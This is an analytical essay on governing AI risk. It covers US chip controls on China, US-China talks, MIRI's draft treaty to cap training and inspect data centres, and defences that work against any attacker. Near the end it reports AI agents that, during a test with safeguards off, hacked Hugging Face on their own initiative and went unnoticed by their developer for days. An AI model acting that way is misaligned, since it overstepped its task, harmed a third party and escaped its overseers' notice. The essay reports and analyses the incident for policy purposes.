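Both columns give cloud checks a high priority, but a government that funds them would still have to choose between a few hundred thorough ownership investigations and automated monitoring of a million small accounts.

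Those who put states first have another reason to start tracking large clusters now. If the United States and China ever agree to limit frontier training, each will want proof that the other is complying, and a government that already counts chips and knows which data centres hold them would have a head start. The firmware features that Toner has in mind for verifying compliance still need much more technical work. Tracking would help even if smugglers learned to evade some of it, because a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide whatever its firmware reports. No comparable agreement could cover people who run downloaded models on eight chips, since there are far too many of them to inspect.

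### Do chip controls aimed at China backfire?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long argued that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. When Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, and their money pays for better Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials had come to a similar view by late 2025. They hoped that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would slow China's drive for chip independence.

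Whether a ban is worth this drawback depends partly on how soon the chips matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China makes 200,000 chips this year and could import 600,000, and that its own output grows by 40 per cent a year with imports and 80 per cent under a ban.

| Years from now | Yearly supply with imports | Yearly supply under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 880,000 | 360,000 |
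| 2 | 992,000 | 648,000 |
| 3 | 1,149,000 | 1,166,000 |
| 5 | 1,676,000 | 3,779,000 |

In this scenario, the ban leaves China with fewer new chips than it would otherwise get for three years and more after that, so its total stock stays smaller until the fifth year. That trade-off would be acceptable to someone who expects superintelligence within three years, but not to someone who expects a competition lasting decades. If limits on chipmaking machines kept Chinese output from growing faster under the ban, the objection would be much weaker, which is the argument for the Match Act.

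The H200 sales tested the argument. Washington offered the chips, but Beijing restricted them to depend less on American technology. It was also paying Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic chipmakers to catch up, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported in February. So China pursues independence even when it can buy. That weakens the case for sales, but it doesn't show that the earlier bans were harmless, because they had shown Beijing that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* mentions another Chinese fear, that chips passing through American territory for inspection might come back with hidden vulnerabilities, and compulsory tracking features would do little to ease it.

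The objection also concerns cooperation with China. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures to the November rule, which took effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). People who worry mainly about terrorists have reason to care about this, because they need Beijing's help with Chinese open-weight models more than they need any chip control.

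Defenders of the controls can answer that China has its own reasons to keep weapons advice from terrorists, whatever chips it can buy, and that Washington can offer to relax a control in exchange for a concession. The two governments discussed an AI incident line in 2026 while chip controls were in force. This answer is convincing for modest cooperation, such as sharing the names of people who have tried to misuse a model. It is much less convincing for a request that Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights, since open release is one of the ways they compete with American developers who have more chips.

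## What should governments negotiate about?

Washington has to decide which concession it wants before it trades a chip control for one. The United States and China should help each other keep dangerous capabilities from third parties if terrorists and criminals are the main danger, but if state programs are, each government has to accept limits on what it builds itself.

### Working together against third parties

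The essays in the Brookings collection follow the first agenda. They come from Brookings's dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Kyle Chan makes three proposals, and Michael O'Hanlon, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng reply.

Chan first wants common guidelines on what models may output about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons, so that attackers can't just pick the least restrictive model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American services refuse 90 per cent of dangerous requests and Chinese services refuse 50 per cent. A patient attacker will use a Chinese service, so hindering him depends on raising the Chinese figure to 90 per cent rather than the American figure to 99 per cent. Each government therefore has a selfish interest in the other's safeguards.

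Chan's second proposal is to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, their patterns of behaviour and their likely aims. The third is an emergency line. He imagines a group that attacks one country and makes the attack seem to come from another. Officials who could call each other at once might clear this up before anyone retaliated. They would also use the line in quiet periods to discuss new risks.

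Guidelines on outputs don't bind anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, so governments would also need a rule on when a developer may publish weights. Chan's proposals don't explicitly include such a rule.

### Where the four writers disagree

O'Hanlon thinks AI and microbiology will be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, because computers and biological laboratories lack large, distinctive buildings that inspectors can recognise. He notes that governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He supports some smaller measures, such as screening the people who use advanced DNA synthesis tools. He ends with what he calls a provocation, that China and Taiwan should find a way to live together that both can accept. He argues that dealing with small groups depends on better relations between the major powers.

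Zheng, by contrast, thinks that a minimal agreement on model safety could itself make relations between the two countries more stable. Qi similarly expects trust to grow out of small, practical projects, such as technical exchanges between regulators. On their view, diplomats can start with AI safety and hope that it helps with the rest, whereas O'Hanlon's view implies that they should work on Taiwan first.

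The writers also differ on whether cooperation between the United States and China is enough. Chan stresses that American and Chinese developers make the vast majority of the best models. Zheng calls it necessary but far from sufficient, and wants to extend it through the United Nations. Chan's view fits the present better, but a given level of AI capability gets cheaper to reach every year. If ten countries had capable developers and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of enforcing the common rules, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

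Qi adds that safeguards must not hold back poorer countries or limit the spread of AI in general, and Zheng also rejects blanket denial of technology. Both would probably oppose a general ban on publishing model weights. A rule that delayed publication only for models that failed a test for dangerous abilities would fit their conditions better.

### A treaty to limit states' own programs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) Technical Governance Team, set out the second agenda as a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed principles from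 nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

The treaty would start with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the treaty would eventually have to apply everywhere.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
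|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Owning more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |
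| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Restricted |

Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H200, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as many operations as the treaty's training limit, and training Grok 4 took perhaps 500 times as many. People could keep running existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Because the treaty couldn't withdraw open weights that people already have, it limits how much further anyone may train them.

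The restriction on research is the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, reaching a given ability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before. At that rate, in less than six years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶. They dislike restricting research but think the cap would gradually lose its effect otherwise.

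### Could anyone check compliance?

Each member would have 120 days to list its large chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Inspectors would then watch the factories that make new chips. This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

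Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. Chips connected by slow cables could run models but could not work together to train them on a large scale. Chips that reliably report their own use to a distant inspector may be two to five years away, so at first inspectors would have to be on site.

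Secret data centres are the harder problem. The table shows how easy each would be to find, according to the draft, and how long each would take to train a model. The training times use the draft's assumption that chips run at half their top speed for 8-bit calculations.

| Hidden H100 chips | Could others find the site? | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
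| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 160 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 2 months |

A site with 1,000 chips might escape notice and would exceed the treaty's limit in under two weeks, but it would need 16 years to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's. So inspectors could probably prevent a secret project from overtaking today's best models, but they couldn't reliably enforce the treaty's limit. The project would need less time if it also found better training methods, and that kind of research takes few people and is hard to detect by satellite.

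The draft therefore also relies on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum.

A member could also request a surprise inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. On the draft's wording, either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but the inspection system would fail in the two countries where it matters most.

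### Enforcement and countries outside the treaty

A violator would first face sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the draft would allow members to take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This resembles the sabotage that MAIM relies on, except that the states would agree on the rules beforehand.

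Countries that stayed out would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring. They too could face Protective Actions if they worked towards superintelligence. Joining would therefore bring access to chips and some safety from attack. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters first.

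These terms are stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Scher and colleagues think even one failure would be too many. The treaty has 191 parties and probably limited the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Precedents in weapons law

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and mainly governs states' own conduct. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorists.

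UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, is the closest model for the first agenda. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard the relevant materials and control their borders and exports. The resolution does not change existing treaties on states' own weapons. A committee reviews governments' reports on their laws but has no inspectors of its own.

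An AI version could require every government to make its companies test models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and check who their customers are. It could also address Zheng's worry about third countries, because a Security Council resolution can bind every UN member without a treaty for each to ratify. The United States, China and the other permanent members would have to agree on it, since each has a veto. Enforcement would be its weakness. A poor country may lack the officials to carry out such rules, which is one reason Qi wants the United States and China to help others build up their regulators. And unlike uranium, weights can't be locked up once someone has published them.

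Weapons treaties can cover both state programs and non-state actors. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans states from having chemical weapons and also requires them to pass laws that apply to companies and private citizens. An AI treaty would have to do the same, since private companies do most of the training that the MIRI draft would ban.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks produced no substantive results. That November, their presidents agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls the agreement largely symbolic but takes it as evidence that the two governments can agree about unacceptable dangers.

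In May 2026, around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which was close to Chan's agenda. When Xi came to Washington in September, the two governments put something more general in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. They set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with a further exchange due in November.

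The texts differ mainly in their name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI". So the American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, doesn't mean they are about systems vastly better than humans.

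The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

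Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The next day Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would take place.

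Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

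| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | In both governments' written statements |
| Channel for AI incidents | In both governments' written statements |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent's remarks in May |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent's speech in November |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview in November |
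| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, without details |
| Limits on training, or inspections of data centres | Neither side has accepted any |

No public sign of a more detailed AI agreement had appeared by early December. Military talks have continued separately. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters between their forces. A memorandum on preventing accidents is making slow progress. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December.

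### Is misuse by non-state actors the easier subject?

Zheng thinks it is, since neither country would have to restrain its own AI development. Cooperation on drugs and online fraud gives him some support. Xi said in Shenzhen that this cooperation had produced good results, and Trump claims that fentanyl entering the United States by sea has fallen by 97 per cent. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan takes the fentanyl case as evidence that practical cooperation is possible where interests overlap. The cooperation on fentanyl continued while the two governments were arguing about chips.

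However, the AI talks don't show that non-state misuse is easier to agree on. Bessent mentioned it in May, but the AI passages in the September statements don't. The two governments have reached understandings about their own forces, on nuclear decisions in 2024 and on military decisions in 2026. These seem to have been possible because neither government had to give up much and nobody has to verify them. How much governments would have to give up may predict a proposal's chances better than whether it targets states or terrorists.

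| | Costs each side little | Costs each side a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at non-state actors | An emergency line, general advice on testing | A common rule on publishing weights |
| Aimed at state programs | A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | A cap on training, with inspections |

Rivalry can also add risks to measures that look easy. Suppose an American company catches Chinese-speaking hackers and doesn't know whether they are criminals or contractors for the Chinese government. If Washington gives Beijing their names, it may be revealing that it has found a Chinese spying operation. The methods that expose criminals using shared accounts can also expose Chinese companies that copy American models, so explaining those methods to Beijing could help the companies hide. By the May summit, a White House memo had already accused Chinese groups of stealing American AI on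 an "industrial scale", according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The comparison with drugs also doesn't hold for open-weight models, because Chinese companies use them to compete with American companies. China and the United States both have an interest in stopping a terrorist who uses such a model, but their interests diverge on whether the company should have published it.

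O'Hanlon is too pessimistic if he means that no cooperation is possible before relations improve. The new chip rule angered Beijing, yet Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days later. But the talks so far don't show whether such cooperation will calm the wider rivalry, as Zheng hopes, because neither side has had to give anything up.

### The case against a treaty, and the replies

Neither government wants the treaty that MIRI proposes. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and back in Washington he said that "whoever wins SI wins". Scher and colleagues admit that the political will is missing, but say governments could begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. Formal limits would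 come later, if leaders became more worried.

The 2026 talks have covered parts of the first two steps, which is mildly encouraging. But a hotline doesn't naturally lead to a cap on training, because a government can want to avoid an accidental war and still want to win the AI race.

Another objection is that governments should wait until they know which models are dangerous. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as any further training. This reply is particularly strong for open-weight models, because a limit agreed after the weights are published comes too late. It is weaker for a model that a developer can keep secure while testing it.

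The drawbacks are also large. The world would give up some of AI's benefits, the United States would lose its lead, and inspectors might learn industrial or military secrets. Governments would gain new powers to watch researchers and data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify accepting them, and that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more than inspectors would. How convincing this is depends on whether one accepts the 10 per cent figure. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or higher. The view is common in the field, but most respondents gave a lower figure.

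I think the strongest objection is that the treaty would be hard to enforce against its two leading members. Sanctions and a chip embargo might stop a small country, but if the United States or China broke the treaty, the last resort would be an attack on a nuclear power, with the same danger of escalation as under MAIM. The treaty would hold between these two only while both preferred it to a race. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violations.

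That treaty still removed a class of missiles for three decades, so an agreement doesn't have to last forever to be useful. It doesn't have to cover everything either. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise begin with a higher limit than the MIRI draft's, which would make it easier to verify. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations, compared with 12 days under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues prefer the lower limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous. Negotiators would have to choose between a limit they can check and one that leaves a wider margin of safety.

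Governments could agree to give each other advance notice of very large training runs without accepting either limit. A government worried about a race would learn what its rival was about to build, and one worried about terrorists would have more time to prepare before an equally capable open-weight model appeared. This would be a bigger concession than a hotline, because companies would have to reveal some of their plans to a foreign government, but a much smaller one than a cap.

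## Can the two threats be separated?

Advance notice of large training runs would help against both rival states and terrorists, partly because a small group can end up with what a state builds. A government can give a capability away, lose it, or let its companies publish it. A small group can also carry out an attack that one government blames on another. Some of these links have already appeared in espionage and cybercrime, but others are still hypothetical.

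### From a state to a group

The most direct link between the two threats is state sponsorship. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports a finding by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began to use AI, including DeepSeek and other open models, for mundane tasks and for writing malware. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, but the finding suggests that government-backed hackers use the same free models as ordinary criminals.

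No government is known to have given a terrorist group an AI model for a mass-casualty attack. But the possibility weakens the case for building policy around non-state actors. That case assumes that small groups depend on suppliers who can refuse them, and a state sponsor could provide the chips, experts and laboratories that suppliers withhold.

Governments also lose control of their own tools, as happened with Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that the US military contractor L3Harris probably designed it for Western spies. An employee seems to have sold it to the Russian government, according to *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026). *New Coruna iOS exploit kit deployed in espionage and crypto theft campaigns* (Cybersecurity Help)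 reports that a customer of the surveillance company that built the kit used it in targeted attacks in early 2025, and that by that summer it had appeared in attacks on Ukrainians. Its users included a suspected Russian espionage group and a Chinese crime gang.

AI models can leak too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. But nobody has publicly documented a case in which a state stole a model's weights and a criminal or terrorist group then got them. The possibility still weakens the case for building efforts around non-state actors, because a developer worried only about terrorists would have to keep out foreign spies as well. Coruna took months to spread, though, and if stolen weights took as long, an open-weight model could match the stolen one by then.

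The best-documented link between the two threats is the publication of model weights. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), an analyst at the security company Halcyon says that criminals used to buy malicious models and stolen access keys from one another, but can now use GLM-5.2 to build their own tools and run them where no provider can see. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* finds that individual criminals increasingly ran automated tools on their own machines in the first half of 2026. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* finds growing criminal interest in open models in late 2025 but no fundamentally new category of attack.

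Publishing models weakens both positions. People who want suppliers to refuse terrorists have to persuade companies backed by a foreign government. People who rely on deterrence designed their threats for a race to superintelligence, and no government is likely to bomb a data centre because a company published a model that its competitors could have matched months earlier.

### When a government blames the wrong actor

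Attackers are already hard to identify. An investigator who finds the Coruna kit on a phone can't tell from the kit alone whether a spy or a thief put it there. In the Brookings essays, Kyle Chan describes a scenario in which a group makes its attack look like another country's, though this remains hypothetical.

Companies can also make this judgement on their own. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) describes an earlier break-in at OpenAI, which its leaders disclosed to staff in April 2023. Some employees feared that China or another foreign power was after the company's technology. The leaders concluded that the intruders had no ties to a foreign government, so they did not inform the FBI. They may have been right, but they kept the case from investigators who could have checked their conclusion.

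AI could make such judgements less reliable. To use invented numbers, suppose a rival state carries out 10 of every 100 serious attacks on a country. Investigators find signs of state-level methods in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. An attack with these signs then has a 31 per cent chance of coming from the rival (8 of 26). If AI helps small groups use similar methods, so that the signs appear in 54 of the other 90, the chance falls to 13 per cent (8 of 62).

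Intelligence agencies have other evidence, such as intercepted messages, so they would seldom have to identify an attacker by its methods alone. But if the evidence is still weak, a government may retaliate against an innocent country, or wait for certainty and never retaliate. This mainly weakens the case for building efforts around state programs, because deterrence requires a government to threaten the right party.

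### Developers and their AI agents

Both threat models focus more on who might want a developer's technology than on what the developer might do with it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (The Irish Times, *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack*, 2026). No person had ordered the attack, and OpenAI calls it an unintended result of a cybersecurity test for which it had switched off certain safeguards. The incident fits neither threat model, since no government or malicious group was behind it.

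Experts disagree about who was responsible for the hack. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that talk of a rogue AI shifts some of the blame away from the company, even though people decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University stresses that the agent seems to have carried out the hack by itself. Both can be right, since the agents chose the target under conditions that people created.

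Cools's point is more useful for policy. A developer has a known address, money and staff, so a government can inspect it, fine it or require it to keep safeguards on, without resorting to a chip embargo or a threat of sabotage. Alabama's attorney general called the incident an "AI lab leak". The comparison is good because governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens even when everyone working there means well.

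The case also shows how long it can take to find out who is behind an attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose it was. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it could not say whether the attackers had used a hosted or an open-weight model. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. Outsiders later linked other incidents to OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that, in one of these incidents, OpenAI employees learned that their AI was responsible only after an outside group had found out.

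Both companies were American, but if a Chinese developer's agents had attacked an American power company, the US government might have spent those days suspecting the Chinese government. An emergency hotline would have helped less than its supporters hope, because Chinese officials could have sincerely denied involvement.

Snyder-Beattie estimated the biological risk only from human actors, but he thinks AI systems might end up posing more risk than all of them together. Even if AI systems posed only as much, the terrorists' share would fall from 80 to 40 per cent of the total, and the state programs' from 15 to 7.5 per cent. An unplanned break-in by an AI agent is weak evidence about a biological catastrophe, but it shows that an agent can do serious harm without a malicious person behind it.

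### Defences that work against any attacker

Because it can be hard to tell who is attacking, some writers would rely more on defences that work against anyone. Qi Haotian argues in the Brookings essays that state and non-state actors use the same models, cloud services and open-source tools, so agreements between governments can't be enough. He sees public health as a partial model. Its early-warning networks link governments, laboratories and companies and can detect an outbreak before anyone knows who caused it.

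Bernardi and colleagues provide a framework for finding such defences. They describe a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Chip controls and model safeguards act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three, on the assumption that the capability will spread.

Their example of a terrorist cyberattack on critical infrastructure includes three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and repair software flaws. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as when a hospital has backup power or a city has practised restarting its grid. Threatening punishment still requires identifying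 the attacker, but defence and remedy do not.

The three also multiply. Expected damage is roughly

*attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from each success*

If avoidance, defence and remedy each reduce one of these factors by 30 per cent, about a third of the damage remains (0.7³ = 0.34). A single measure would have to cut the damage by 66 per cent to do as well.

These measures need to be in place before Toner's adaptation buffer runs out, and she suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the public release of a new ability for a limited time, and researchers can get better at predicting which abilities will come next, so that work on the measures starts earlier.

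Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a political argument for the same approach in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which tend to restrict an activity because of harm that has not yet happened, burden people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seems to have all three features. It responded to a feared attack, burdened Anthropic and its customers, and came in a letter from a government department.

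Kapoor and Narayanan think keeping dangerous abilities from spreading would take more than one order. A government would have to license new models and restrict open weights, and then do the same for the next technology. They compare this to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software. The government largely abandoned those attempts, which would have held back online banking. They also call nonproliferation brittle, because a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

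Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years defenders have used automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders often gained more than attackers because they knew their own systems better. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the older tools find flaws, while the newest AI models can also plan and carry out an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers could take down major websites for a time in the early internet, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended.

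They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government is bad at. A restriction on AI companies needs only one decision by the executive, and the cost falls mainly on the companies.

### What patching does against each attacker

The Coruna exploit kit shows that a defence can work without anyone knowing who the attacker is. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) found that the kit targeted iPhones running software released up to December 2023. A criminal group later used it against ordinary people and could infect anyone who visited its website on a vulnerable iPhone, according to researchers cited in Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026). Installing newer software protected owners against the kit's exploits, whoever was using them.

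But attackers want different things, so the same repairs help more against some than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 hospitals, each with a 10 per cent chance of having missed a critical software fix, and that a government program reduces this chance to 2 per cent. Assume also that any attacker can break into a hospital that has missed the fix, and that a state has a 60 per cent chance of knowing another flaw that has no fix.

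| Attacker | Aim | Before the program | After the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | As many paying victims as possible | 10 vulnerable hospitals on average | 2 vulnerable hospitals on average |
| Terrorist group | Any one hospital | Almost certain to find one | 87% chance of finding one |
| State | One particular hospital | 64% chance of getting in | 61% chance of getting in |

The gang loses four-fifths of its possible victims and may give up, but a terrorist who needs only one success loses much less. To bring his chance of success below 10 per cent, the government would have to cut each hospital's chance of missing the fix to about 0.1 per cent. Since it probably can't, backup power and practice in working without computers are better protection against him than another round of updates.

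The program barely hinders the state. Finding the unknown flaws first, as Mozilla did in Firefox with early access to Mythos, would hinder it more. If that reduced the chance that the state knows an unrepaired flaw from 60 to 20 per cent, its chance of getting in would fall to 22 per cent. Even then, a state that broke in last year may still be inside, and a software update does not necessarily remove it.

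Patching therefore makes it less important to identify an attacker during an attack, but planners still have to decide which attackers worry them most. A country worried about crime should get ordinary organisations to install updates, while one worried about a foreign government should pay experts to search its most important software for unknown flaws.

### Are the buffers long enough?

Critics can fairly object that there may be too little time, since open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on AISI's cyber tasks. For some abilities, that delay is already over. A Lawfare article describes an attacker with little apparent expertise who relied on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to the article, he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer.

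If a hospital needs nine months to prepare and a dangerous ability becomes public five months after it first appears, the hospital is exposed for four months. Better forecasting can close that gap. If tests give warning six months before the ability first appears, the hospital has 11 months to prepare. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to helping them meaningfully. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear effect on whether novices finished, so the warning may have come early. An early warning does little harm if it leads to better disease monitoring, which also helps against natural outbreaks.

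Dangerous capabilities could also spread sooner than forecast. Toner acknowledges that a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. For biological threats, Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience nearly impossible and want governments to set up DNA synthesis screening and disease surveillance before dangerous models exist.

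Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions on access would also delay proliferation by only a few months. If so, a short buffer is a reason to prepare sooner rather than rely on restrictions. But a delay can be worth having if defenders use it, so I think Toner's combination of short delays and rapid preparation is more convincing than either alone.

The delays have to leave defenders with the tools they need. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. A ban on open weights would have denied it that option. Tiered access could solve the problem, but only if providers approve defenders before an emergency.

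### Resilience against frontier programs and loss of control

Toner limits her argument to fixed capabilities that bad actors misuse. Resilience is much less useful against a state's frontier program, because defenders don't know what a superintelligent system might invent, so they can't prepare for it specifically.

Supporters of resilience can reply that a country able to restore its power grid and protect its nuclear forces has less to fear from a rival's sudden lead. That may reduce the pressure to race, as Mazarr hopes. But resilience does not stop the rival's program, and someone who expects the lead to bring a decisive advantage will still want deterrence or a treaty.

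Loss of control is a harder case. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to it, but their example is a gradual one, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI. They suggest limits on automation in important roles, human checks on AI decisions and ways to remove AI systems that make harmful ones. These measures depend on people still being able to recognise and reverse bad decisions. Toner is less optimistic about adapting to machines more capable than us, because we have no experience with such a problem.

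The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It did this without knowing whether it faced a government, a gang or a company's escaped agents. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that the threat was over well before OpenAI noticed. That is encouraging for defences that work against any attacker. But the agents had been active for days, and a much more capable system might leave defenders no time to respond.
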